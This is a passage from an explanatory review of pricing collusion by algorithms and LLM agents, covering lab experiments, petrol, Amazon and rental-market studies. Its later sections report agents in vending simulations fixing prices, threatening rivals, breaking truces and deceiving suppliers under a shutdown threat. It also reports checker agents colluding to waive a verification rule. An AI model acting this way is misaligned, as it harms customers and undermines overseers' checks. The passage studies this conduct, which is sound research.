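| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 |
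| Two DeepSeek, two GPT | −0.11 | 1.55 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The index can be negative even when prices are high. In 14 of 20 runs, the four GPT sellers drifted to prices between 2.8 and 3.2, where most buyers leave the market. GPT sellers also kept other models' prices from settling. Prices settled in 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of 120 without them.

Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. The average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that chance could explain. Markets that paired Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek had higher profits than the average of the two uniform markets, while Claude did worse when paired with DeepSeek or GPT. None of these effects is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. There is stronger evidence that profits were low in markets with one seller of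 each model.

Lee attributes the differences to each model's opening price and when it stops adjusting. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models almost stopped changing them. A market with Gemini sellers therefore tends to settle at a higher price.

Gemini sellers gained less than rivals that charged less. When Gemini competed with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79, and their profit indices were 0.59 and 0.87. After period 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time.

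Undercutting often goes unpunished in these markets, so the high price is not clearly collusion in the strict sense. The DeepSeek sellers did not take full advantage of the lack of punishment. At the average prices, one of them could have raised its profit for the period by about 30% by cutting its price to 1.51. They may have expected retaliation, or they may never have tried so large a cut.

Lee acknowledges that the ranking of models will soon be out of date, but large differences between models also appear with two sellers. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) reports an average profit index of 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.56 for GPT-5 and −2.20 for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Results from one model are therefore weak evidence of how another will behave.

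### The same model with different information

Bichler and colleagues found equally large differences between agents running on the same kind of model. Some agents read the full history, including the rival's prices, and chose a price every period. Others saw only a summary of their own results, and every 25 or 50 periods they set the odds of charging each price. In the market where the cheapest seller gets every sale, buyers kept only 15% of the available gain when two agents of the first kind competed, compared with 95% for two of the second kind.

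The researchers changed one feature at a time in the two-seller pricing game to find out which difference mattered. Asking for odds instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the rise above the Nash price. This fits Keppo and colleagues' result on unequal data.

But limited information does not always make an agent compete. In one run, an agent with the full history faced one with a summary, and each could see the other's price. Over the last 100 periods, the full-history agent always charged the maximum of 0.36. The summary agent matched that price two-thirds of the time and charged one step less the rest of the time, when it took every sale. It earned 66% of the profit. When the summary agent could not see its rival's price, prices rose and fell in cycles and averaged 0.26, but it still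 earned 71% of the profit.

In this pattern, which Bichler and colleagues call anchor-and-harvest, one agent keeps returning to a high price and another undercuts it. Which agent profits more can depend on the model. In a similar pairing on Gemini 3 Flash, the agent with the summary took 86% of the profit. On GPT-5.6 Terra with more reasoning, the agent with the full history took 96%.

High prices did not survive in their three-seller mixes. The agents undercut one another, and prices ended between 0.112 and 0.118, at or near the Nash level. In Lee's market, by contrast, two DeepSeek sellers priced below two Gemini sellers and the average price stayed high. The demand formulas could explain the difference. In Lee's market, a seller that charges 1.79 against a rival's 1.85 sells only about 27% more than that rival. Where the cheapest seller gets every sale, any undercut leaves the others with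 none, so they have a much stronger reason to respond.

### When sellers take prices from a shared model

The copies in these experiments ran on the same model, but the model did not learn from the market. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses two sellers that are more closely connected, because both get their prices from one LLM that its provider periodically retrains on the results. The LLM has some tendency to recommend high prices, and its output fidelity measures how closely its recommendations follow that tendency.

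A simplified example using the profits from the two-seller game shows why fidelity matters. Suppose that in each period the LLM leans towards either the monopoly price or the Nash price. Each seller independently receives the price the LLM leans towards with probability equal to the fidelity, and the other price otherwise. Retraining then makes the LLM lean more towards whichever price earned more on average.

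At a fidelity of 50%, the two sellers' price recommendations are unrelated. A seller that receives the monopoly price earns 0.228 on average, while one that receives the Nash price earns 0.295, so retraining favours the Nash price. At 100%, both sellers always receive the same price. The monopoly price then earns 0.337 and the Nash price 0.223, so retraining favours the monopoly price. The monopoly price looks better here because the data never include one seller undercutting the other.

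In this example, retraining always leads to the Nash price if fidelity is below the threshold of about 80%. Above the threshold, the outcome depends on how often the LLM leans towards the monopoly price at the start. At 90% fidelity, an LLM that starts above about 13% rises to about 95%, while one that starts below 13% ends up at the Nash price. Even an LLM that reaches 95% recommends the low price one time in seven.

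Cao and Hu find a similar threshold in their own model, with the same two stable outcomes above it. If the LLM starts with a strong enough tendency towards high prices, retraining it on larger batches of data makes them more certain, because random variation averages out. High prices don't depend on the sellers being patient or punishing each other. In this model, the reliable, reproducible recommendations that firms usually want can keep prices high.

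In a later version of *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu add that anything that loosens the link between the LLM's tendency and the sellers' prices, including using different providers, pushes the market towards competition. Lee's finding that mixing providers did not reliably lower profits doesn't contradict this, because nobody retrained the models in Lee's study on the sellers' results.

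Sharing a model can also keep prices high when sellers set a separate price for each customer. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) examines firms whose predictions about customers contain the same errors, for example because they bought data from the same supplier. If only one of two firms mistakes a customer for a big spender, the other can offer a lower price, but if both use the same model, both may make the mistake and charge the customer a high price.

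### Firms that choose how much to produce

In Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, firms chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. Their total output set the price.

LLM agents reached competitive prices when their rivals always chose the Nash output or responded to recent market results with the most profitable output. When the LLM agents faced each other, they produced less and prices stayed above the Nash level. The highest prices were 200% above the Nash price (triple) according to the paper's abstract, but 200% of the Nash price (double) according to its introduction.

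Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents were not just bad at the task, because their investments were close to optimal. This is only partly convincing, since an agent could invest well and still choose output badly. Investment affects a firm's own costs, but choosing output is harder because it also requires forecasting what rivals will do.

In markets with firms of different sizes, medium and large firms held back output, while small firms produced about the Nash equilibrium amount or more. Similarly, in Lee's markets, the sellers that kept the price up left extra sales to others. When the few largest firms had to choose their most profitable reply each period, prices returned to the Nash level, even though the other firms still used LLMs.

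Lee also cites a quantity-setting experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who paired agents running on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pairs from different providers colluded about as much as pairs from the same provider, by the researchers' measure.

### Does adding sellers lower prices?

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents. They report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level, but measured all three from the Nash price for two sellers. The Nash price falls as sellers join the market, so the comparison understates the rise. The table recalculates the rise using the same demand formula. Its last column gives the lowest discount factor that sustains the monopoly price if a price cut leads to the Nash price forever.

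| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Above own Nash price | Discount factor needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 22% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 0.62 |

Five sellers still charged about 15% more than the Nash price, even though their prices never settled and the reported figure is the lowest of the five. Adding a third seller to a market of two made buyers worse off, even though it gave them another product to choose from. At the agents' average prices, the average buyer's gain fell from 0.42 to 0.35.

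The agents' prompts gave them a discount factor of 0.95, well above every threshold in the table, so a greater temptation to cut prices does not explain why four and five sellers charged less than three. A more likely reason is that larger groups have more trouble arriving at the same price. Four sellers took 542 periods on average to do so, compared with 208 for three.

The three-seller results may also involve some luck. The sellers' price of 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price, but it is also a round number and twice the cost. Tran and Yu's trained agents settled on the same price with only two sellers. Running the three-seller market in different units would show whether the agents had found the monopoly price or just a convenient number.

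Other experiments found high prices with four sellers. Lee's four Claude agents set prices 80% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, compared with 42% for the four agents of Keppo and colleagues. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, three agents with full histories charged an average of 0.26 near the end, while four charged the maximum of 0.36. Anthropic's agents agreed on price floors in a game with three to eight sellers, but they could send each other private messages.

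The choice of model and prompt explains some of this conflict. Lee's four DeepSeek agents covered only 24% of the distance, which is closer to what Keppo and colleagues found with a different DeepSeek model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, *Faithful yet Collusive* reports a two-seller profit index of 0.72 with one prompt and 0.02 with another, while Lee found 0.79 with four sellers. The two studies differ in other ways, and the two-seller result comes from six runs, but the prompt seems to have mattered more than the number of sellers.

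The price limits in the experiments may explain more of it. Lee's agents could charge between 0 and 5. Claude's opening price of 2.50 is the midpoint of that range, and Gemini's 3.00 is the midpoint between the cost of 1 and the maximum. If the agents took their opening prices from these midpoints, adding sellers would not have changed where they started. Both models then stopped adjusting early, and four of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers settled at their opening price of 3.00. In Bichler and colleagues' market, the maximum price was the monopoly price, so agents that charged the maximum reached the monopoly price without searching for it.

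Keppo and colleagues' four agents kept adjusting for hundreds of periods, which gave them more chances to undercut one another. None of these experiments varied the maximum price and the number of sellers together. Doing so would show whether extra sellers restore competition or whether the agents mostly stop near their starting price.

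## What do prices in real markets show?

Sellers in real markets differ in size, costs and software, unlike those in most experiments. But researchers can't pause a real market, copy it and force one seller to cut its price, so they can only study what happened.

Researchers rarely know which firms use pricing software, let alone which algorithm. Firms also choose whether to adopt it. Suppose a petrol station buys pricing software because it learns that its only rival is about to close. The closure would raise its margin even without the software. Margins are also hard to measure, because most firms keep their costs private. And if software does raise margins, it may do so by forecasting demand better rather than by softening competition.

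### German petrol stations

German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study pricing software that became widely available in Germany in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices.

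Two of the co-authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article of the same name. The researchers tracked how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week with the clearest break in the station's behavior. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017. In a January 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues had used three measures and counted about 30%, so at least one version must have misclassified many stations.

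Stations choose whether to adopt the software, so the researchers used an instrument, something that affects adoption but should not otherwise affect a station's margin. Their instrument was the share of a brand's stations that had adopted. If a brand's headquarters subsidises the software, a village station may install it for reasons unrelated to the village. The instrument would fail if brands changed something else at the same time, such as their general pricing policy. But that should also have raised margins at stations without local rivals, where margins did not change significantly.

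The table gives the results from the 2021 draft, which treats each ZIP code as a market.

| Market | Change in average margin |
| --- | --- |
| One station, which adopts | Not significant |
| Two stations, one adopts | None |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 cents per litre, about 38% |

Where both stations adopted, prices rose by 4 cents per litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. The published version found the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted. This pattern is more reliable than any one figure for the size of the increase, which was 28% in Assad's 2020 working paper, 30% in MSI's (2024) announcement of a talk by Ershov, and almost 40% in Clark and Ershov's summary.

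Better forecasting doesn't explain the pattern well, because it should also help a station with no rivals or one whose rival has no software. A difference in speed between sellers doesn't explain it either, because it should raise margins when only one station adopts. But Brown and MacKay also argue in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that fast software can support collusive prices without the usual collusive strategies if every seller has it.

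Two other findings suggest that stations were punishing rivals' price cuts. Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software, which would fit software that slowly learns to keep prices high. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The method partly explains the speed of the response, because the researchers used fast responses to identify adopters. It doesn't explain the difference between cuts and rises, which is also hard to attribute to short-sighted sellers because they would normally follow both.

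Matching a rival's price cuts may deter them, but the records don't show whether the software learned to match cuts or came with a rule to do so. Shell had already introduced a price-matching policy in 2015. Price experiments that happened to move together could also explain the delay and the need for two adopters, especially if both stations used the same product. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, but Assad and colleagues could not observe which software each station used.

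The German study is good evidence that margins rise when pricing programs compete with each other, but weaker evidence that punishment is the reason.

### Repricing tools on Amazon

When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, most buyers click the main purchase button, and Amazon usually gives that sale to the cheapest offer. Many sellers use a repricing tool that undercuts the cheapest rival by a set amount, down to a minimum price. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) found that sellers cut their prices by 16.9% when they started using such tools and that market prices fell by 9.7%, so the software made customers better off at first.

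Constant undercutting leaves sellers with little profit, so the companies that make these tools added a resetting rule, which regularly raises the price, hoping that rivals will follow. This can work. Suppose two sellers offer a product that costs nothing to supply, and the cheaper one sells 20 − p units at price p, so the monopoly price is 10. The sellers take turns changing their prices. One always charges 1 less than its rival. The other also undercuts by 1, but raises its price to 16 whenever it would otherwise charge 4. The first seller then raises its price to 15, and prices start falling again.

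Over the full 12-turn cycle, buyers face an average price of 9.6, and the sellers together earn 89% of the monopoly profit. If both sellers had only undercut each other, the price would have fallen to its minimum and stayed there. The undercutter gets 57% of the profit, so leading prices up costs the resetter some profit, as it did for the Gemini sellers in Lee's experiments.

Musolff found that in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted resetting. A product that went through both changes would end up at about its original price. But price cycles were still rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool. Musolff's model suggests they could become much more common, with prices averaging the monopoly level over a cycle.

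This is price leadership, in which one seller raises its price and others follow. It doesn't require punishment, because the undercutter follows to stay just below its rival. The tools use prices that anyone can see, and the rules don't forecast demand, so neither shared private data nor better forecasting explains the result. Sellers chose the resetting rule themselves, and usually set daily resets for the early morning, when a high price loses few sales. The study therefore shows that simple software can raise prices, but not that agents learn to do so on their own.

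Not all the evidence from online shops points to higher prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) considers how sellers can also reduce the price of sponsored listings together. In its sales data, the link between algorithm use and product price becomes more negative as searching gets harder for customers. When agents bid less against one another for advertising, sellers have lower costs to pass on, so customers can gain from that cooperation while the platform loses revenue.

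### Firms that hire for AI pricing

The petrol and Amazon studies each cover one market. *The Rise of AI Pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compares firms across the economy, using job advertisements for pricing staff with AI skills to measure adoption of AI pricing. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt it, and adopters' sales, employment, assets and markups grew faster.

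The link between AI pricing and markups is small. A January 2026 bulletin from the Kansas City Fed reports that when AI jobs make up one percentage point more of a firm's pricing jobs, its markup grows by a further 0.3% over the whole period. A firm that would otherwise charge 1.300 times its cost would charge 1.304 times. The same difference in AI jobs is associated with additional growth of just over 1% in sales and nearly 3% in employment.

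AI pricing can raise a firm's markups even when the firm has no rivals to collude with. Suppose a shop pays 2 for an item that weekday customers will buy at up to 6 and weekend customers at up to 9. If the shop can't tell the two groups apart, it does best to charge everyone 6, earning 4 per sale. If it uses software to find the pattern, it charges 6 on weekdays and 9 at weekends, earning 5.50 per sale on average. Adams and colleagues explain their findings with a similar model, in which a monopolist invests in AI to learn about demand.

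The growth in sales and employment is also easier to explain by better forecasting than by collusion, which usually means selling less. But growing firms may simply hire more of every kind of specialist. Job advertisements are an imprecise measure of whether a firm uses AI pricing itself. According to the Kansas City Fed, the firm that posted the most was Deloitte, a consultancy that may be hiring people to work on its clients' prices. The data also don't show whether a firm's direct rivals use AI pricing, and the results of the petrol study depended on that.

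### Rental software: forecasting or coordination?

Many US landlords get recommended rents from software. Until 2017, the two main products were RealPage's YieldStar and a competitor's LRO, which RealPage bought that December. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) searched old surveys, press releases and social media for the names of management companies that used the software. They combined the names with annual data on rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. The sample grew over time, reaching about 37,000 buildings by 2019.

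Calder-Wang and Kim separate two effects that lead to different predictions. Responsive pricing means the software reacts to changes in demand faster than a person would. Coordinated pricing means it recommends the rents that maximise its users' joint profit, whether or not anyone agreed to this.

| Comparison | Responsive, falling demand | Responsive, rising demand | Coordinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
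| Users and non-users in the same market | Users have lower rents, fewer vacancies | Users have higher rents, more vacancies | Users have the same or higher rents, more vacancies |
| Users in markets where more landlords use the software | Lower rents, more vacancies | Higher rents, fewer vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies |

During the recession of 2008–2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and had fewer vacancies than similar buildings without it. During the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Coordination can't explain the lower rents in the recession, so they are strong evidence that the software made rents more responsive to market conditions. The higher rents in the recovery are consistent with both responsiveness and coordination.

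In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies. This fits coordination but not responsive pricing alone. But higher local costs could produce the same pattern if they were more common where more buildings used the software.

### Testing for joint pricing

Calder-Wang and Kim did not know landlords' costs, so they estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. From this, they calculated the markup each landlord would charge if it maximised its own profit, and the markup it would charge if users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the rent gives an implied cost, and the better explanation of the rents is the one with more plausible implied costs.

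Suppose two similar apartments rent for $1,450 and $1,425, and the more expensive one is surrounded by buildings that use the same software. If the theory of individual pricing predicts a markup of $425 for both, the first apartment must cost $25 more to run. If the theory of joint pricing predicts markups of $450 and $425, both cost $1,000 to run. Unless there is a reason for costs to be higher where similar buildings share software, joint pricing is the better explanation. The real test makes this comparison across many apartments, using features of nearby buildings that should affect demand but not costs.

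The test favoured joint pricing among YieldStar users and among LRO users before the 2017 sale. It found no significant evidence of joint pricing between users of different software, which makes it less likely that a large landlord was leading rents up across the whole market. Annual data can't show whether landlords punished one another for lowering rents.

RealPage says its software uses pooled rent data to estimate how sensitive renters are to price. The software could use those estimates to find the best rent for each landlord individually or for all its users together. Calder-Wang and Kim can't tell which it does. It might even do the second by accident, if its data come mostly from landlords who raised rents at the same time. But joint pricing may not require pooled private data. LRO needed less of its users' private data than YieldStar did, according to the US government's complaint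 against RealPage, yet the test favoured joint pricing among LRO's users too.

The test compares only two theories, so a third could fit better than either. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) points out that sharing information can change rents even when every landlord maximises its own profit, and proposes a method for separating that effect from collusion.

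RealPage's purchase of LRO might have provided a cleaner test of whether the software coordinated rents. If the merger had led users of both products to price jointly, rents should have risen most where both had a substantial share of the market. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents or occupancy in the following year. This could mean that the software did not coordinate rents, but RealPage also kept the two systems and their databases separate, so the purchase may not have made coordination any easier.

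### What the software may cost renters

In their paper of 18 February 2026, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each apartment priced with the software in 2019. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for the 4.2 million apartments they cite comes to $1.26 billion. In slides for a conference six days later, they give $53 a month, or about $2.7 billion a year. They caution that the result is not forensic evidence of collusion. They also think $53 is probably too low, because competing landlords tend to raise their rents when others do.

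In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, the Council of Economic Advisers (2024) estimated the cost of coordination through pricing software at $70 a month, or 4% of rent, for a total of about $3.8 billion in 2023. The estimate is meant to exclude the software's other effects on rents. It assumes that landlords using the same software set prices jointly, so it is not independent evidence that they did.

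The estimated effect of joint pricing on rents depends heavily on how renters respond to price. In its appendix, the Council of Economic Advisers used two figures from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. A building that raised its rent by 1% would lose 4.79% of its demand if it acted alone, but only 1.93% if all buildings did the same. The Council chose values between these according to how many apartments used the pricing software. Under the standard pricing formula, a landlord with a cost of $1,000 would charge $1,264 alone and $1,325 if a quarter of the market priced jointly, an increase of 5%. If the losses in demand were instead 3.26% and 1.30%, as in the February 2026 slides, the increase would be 8%.

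Full buildings may also limit what landlords can gain from coordinating. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in PYMNTS that because each building has a fixed number of apartments, a landlord can charge a high rent without the neighbour's cooperation when the neighbour's building is nearly full. If the building next door has only two empty apartments, at most two tenants can move there after a rent increase. An empty apartment also has some value, because a tenant willing to pay more may come along later. This could explain why software that forecasts well would accept more vacancies, but not why the pattern was stronger where neighbours used the same product.

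### What would count as evidence on LLM agents

The petrol records end in 2018 and the rental records in 2019, before firms could use LLM agents to set prices. In *AI and collusion* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority cites the petrol and Amazon studies as evidence from real markets, but it cites only simulations for LLM agents. It also says that the current reality of AI agents "may be modest". Anthropic's experiments with a small shop and an employee marketplace involved real goods, but neither showed how rival firms' agents price against each other over months.

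A convincing study would need data on which sellers use which model, what prompts they give it, how often a person overrides its price, and what each seller's costs and sales are. Prices alone can't show whether a seller has found a better price or is benefiting from weaker competition.

Firms usually test the software on some of their own products, but such a test could miss the effect. In the German duopolies, margins didn't change until both stations had adopted the software. Researchers would therefore have to compare whole markets in which none, some or all of the sellers use agents, and follow them for more than a year.

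They would also need a change in pricing unrelated to local conditions. Model updates and outages could provide one, since they affect every seller using the same provider on the same day. Testing whether rivals punish price cuts would require some sellers to cut prices at random times, as in the experiments' forced deviations.

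## Can an operator set an agent's stance and keep it there?

The operator of an LLM agent writes its prompt, chooses its model and decides what it remembers. If these choices fully determine the agent's stance, it is fair to expect operators to choose a good one. But the stance may also change in response to rivals, pressure and experience, and then even an operator who writes a careful prompt can end up with an agent that acts in ways nobody chose.

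Prompts clearly give an operator some control. In experiments, Fish and colleagues moved prices with a few lines of text, and Keppo and colleagues lowered prices by telling agents to be short-sighted. The direction of a phrase's effect is harder to predict. Jain and Kiran's *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (2025) describes a small trial in which two firms run by Google's Gemini decided how much of two products to make. One prompt told the agents to dominate the market with aggressive tactics, and the other asked for efficient decisions. With the efficiency prompt, each firm had one product to itself after two rounds, while with the aggressive prompt the firms took five rounds to reach a partial split.

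To see what a full split is worth, suppose each product sells at 15 minus the total quantity and costs nothing to make, as in the quantity game of Yao and colleagues. Two firms that compete in both products each earn 25 per product, or 50 in total. If they take one product each, they each earn 56.25, and the price rises from 5 to 7.50. Jain and Kiran report no prices or profits, and they seem to have run each prompt only once, so the difference between two rounds and five could be chance. Still, an aggressive prompt didn't stop the firms from starting to divide the market.

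### Seller chat and pressure from above

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) put LLM agents in such a market, where the sellers could chat with one another and a chief executive pressed them for higher margins. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that monitoring the sellers and restricting their messages reduced coordination.

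Cahyono later tried the same market with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna in a pilot with five buyers and five sellers. The competitive price was $90. After 20 hours of trading with chat and pressure, the price was $97.13 in one of the five sessions and between $86.68 and $90.50 in the other four. Cahyono then copied each session and removed the pressure in some of the copies. The price didn't move in any of the copies over the next ten hours.

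This is weak evidence about pressure, because nothing in the market would have pulled a high price down. Each seller had one lot to sell per hour and couldn't sell more by undercutting. In one set of the pilot's copies, Cahyono wiped the sellers' memories and their chat, but the sellers read the public record of trades and went on charging the old price. An operator that resets its own agent doesn't erase that record, so the agent may return to the old price.

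The evidence on chat between agents is more consistent. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, describes eight-round auctions in which every model tested used a message channel to agree on price floors and enforce them, though no prompt suggested it. Anthropic's pricing agents also agreed on floors when they had a private channel, which an operator can choose whether to provide.

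### A simulated year of vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a year to make as much money as it can. In one version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The web page *Andon Labs*, which is based on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a prompt that threatened agents with shutdown if they made less money than their rivals.

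The first widely reported cartel involved Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model recruited all three of its competitors, according to Claude World. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the model steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers. The table shows what later models did.

| Month (2026) | Models in the Arena | Price agreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
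| May | Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed them, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined them in all six games |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None in four games |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found price fixing but no more of the lying. This corrects Anderson's account, in which both disappeared with Opus 4.8. In one case, the model agreed to coordinate and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened a price war against agents that left the agreed price, and told one of them that it had much larger reserves and would outlast it.

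In the June games, three models in the same market took three different stances, so the task alone did not determine their stance. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers only five of these games, but the company also ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and a larger share of them were about coordination. It still finished behind both rivals.

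The best account of how an agreement broke down comes from July. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15 for bottles of drink that cost the sellers $1.50. Its rivals agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the $2.14 price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for a fine or a disqualification. The management accepted complaints throughout the games but never acted on any.

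The threat of shutdown may explain this behaviour. It gives an agent a reason to finish ahead of the others, and an agreement that everyone keeps puts nobody ahead. An agent gains most if it persuades its rivals to keep their prices high and then undercuts them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 such truces across all its runs, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. Breaking a truce counts against an agent's honesty, but it lowers prices for customers. Opus 5 did more lasting damage to competition when it offered its rivals wholesale discounts only if they charged the retail prices it specified.

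Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three September models colluded, though all three deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. The finding on collusion rests on only four games, and a group of models that colluded in half its games would still go four games without colluding one time in 16. The models also did well without any price agreement. They finished with between $7,930 and $10,530 on average, compared with about $3,200 to $7,400 in July, when TechFeed ranked Sol first and Opus 5 second. Most of that difference may be due to better models.

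The Arena results give operators a reason to be careful with upgrades. A firm that keeps its prompt but moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could get an agent that responds differently to price fixing, although the two models faced different rivals, which may explain the difference. The simulation can't show whether the shutdown threat caused the cartels, because Andon Labs hasn't reported the same games without the threat.

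### When software rewrites the prompt

Some operators let a second model read the agent's results and revise its instructions. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested how this affects prices.

Two GPT-5.2 agents competed in four simulated markets for 30 periods each. Both worked from the same extra instructions, which were empty at the start. After each of three rounds of four markets, a reviewing model went through both agents' records and notes, one market at a time, and revised the instructions to raise profit. Tian told the reviewer to write only general advice, with no specific prices, and forbade it to use the instructions to pass secrets between agents.

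Prices were above the competitive level from the start. After three rounds they were much steadier, and each seller's profit was closer to the monopoly level. The same thing happened in four test markets that the reviewer had never seen, but total profit didn't change significantly.

These findings are consistent if the sellers came to share the profit more evenly. Suppose each would earn 10 at the monopoly price. If one earns 13 and the other 5, they are 3 and 5 away from that level. If both earn 9, each is only 1 away, but the total is still 18. So the revised instructions made the sellers coordinate better without clearly raising what customers paid.

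The instructions are readable and tell the agent to consider its price relative to its competitor's, raise its price when the competitor does, avoid being the most expensive, and stop experimenting once it has found a profitable range. Following rising prices and then no longer experimenting would help two sellers settle on high prices. The instructions don't mention an agreement or a punishment, and a manager could approve all of them as sensible advice.

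In the experiment, the two sellers shared one set of instructions, and the reviewer saw both sellers' records and aimed to raise their combined profit. This is closer to a software company serving two competitors than to two firms that each tune their own agent. A reviewer working for only one seller might have learned to undercut the other, but Tian did not test this.

### Pairs that went on waiving a rule

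An operator that finds its agent colluding might take away the incentive or replace the agent's partner. Cahyono tested both remedies and several others in a checking task that involved no prices.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each check a short computer program for bugs. They then exchange messages and decide whether to accept each other's work. One rule lets an agent accept only after reading the complete log of what the other did. The logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, and the agents can send only two messages of 200 characters each, so an agent that follows the rule always rejects. But the agents earn points for judging correctly whether the work is right, and accepting usually earns them.

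Agents with no history followed the rule. With the reward in place, many pairs eventually accepted each other's summaries. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted, and saved each pair's history after its second collusive episode. He then resumed each history many times, changing one thing each time. The tests used 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the episodes that followed.

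| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each improper acceptance costs 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message from an auditor | 19% | 82% | 86% |
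| The reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never had a reward also scored 0%. So the agents needed the reward to start the behaviour, but their memory of what they had done was enough to sustain it.

An operator that deletes part of an agent's memory can't count on removing the part that sustains the behavior. Without their past messages, GPT-6-Luna pairs stopped completely, but Gemini pairs continued in 45% of episodes and DeepSeek pairs in all of them. The agents' private reflections mattered little for any model. In a smaller test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that could remember only their last five episodes stopped once most of the rewarded episodes had dropped out of memory, while agents with a full memory were still accepting in 72% of episodes at the end.

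Replacing one partner after the reward had stopped ended joint acceptance in every run, because the new agent always followed the rule. The agent that stayed still accepted improperly in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini.

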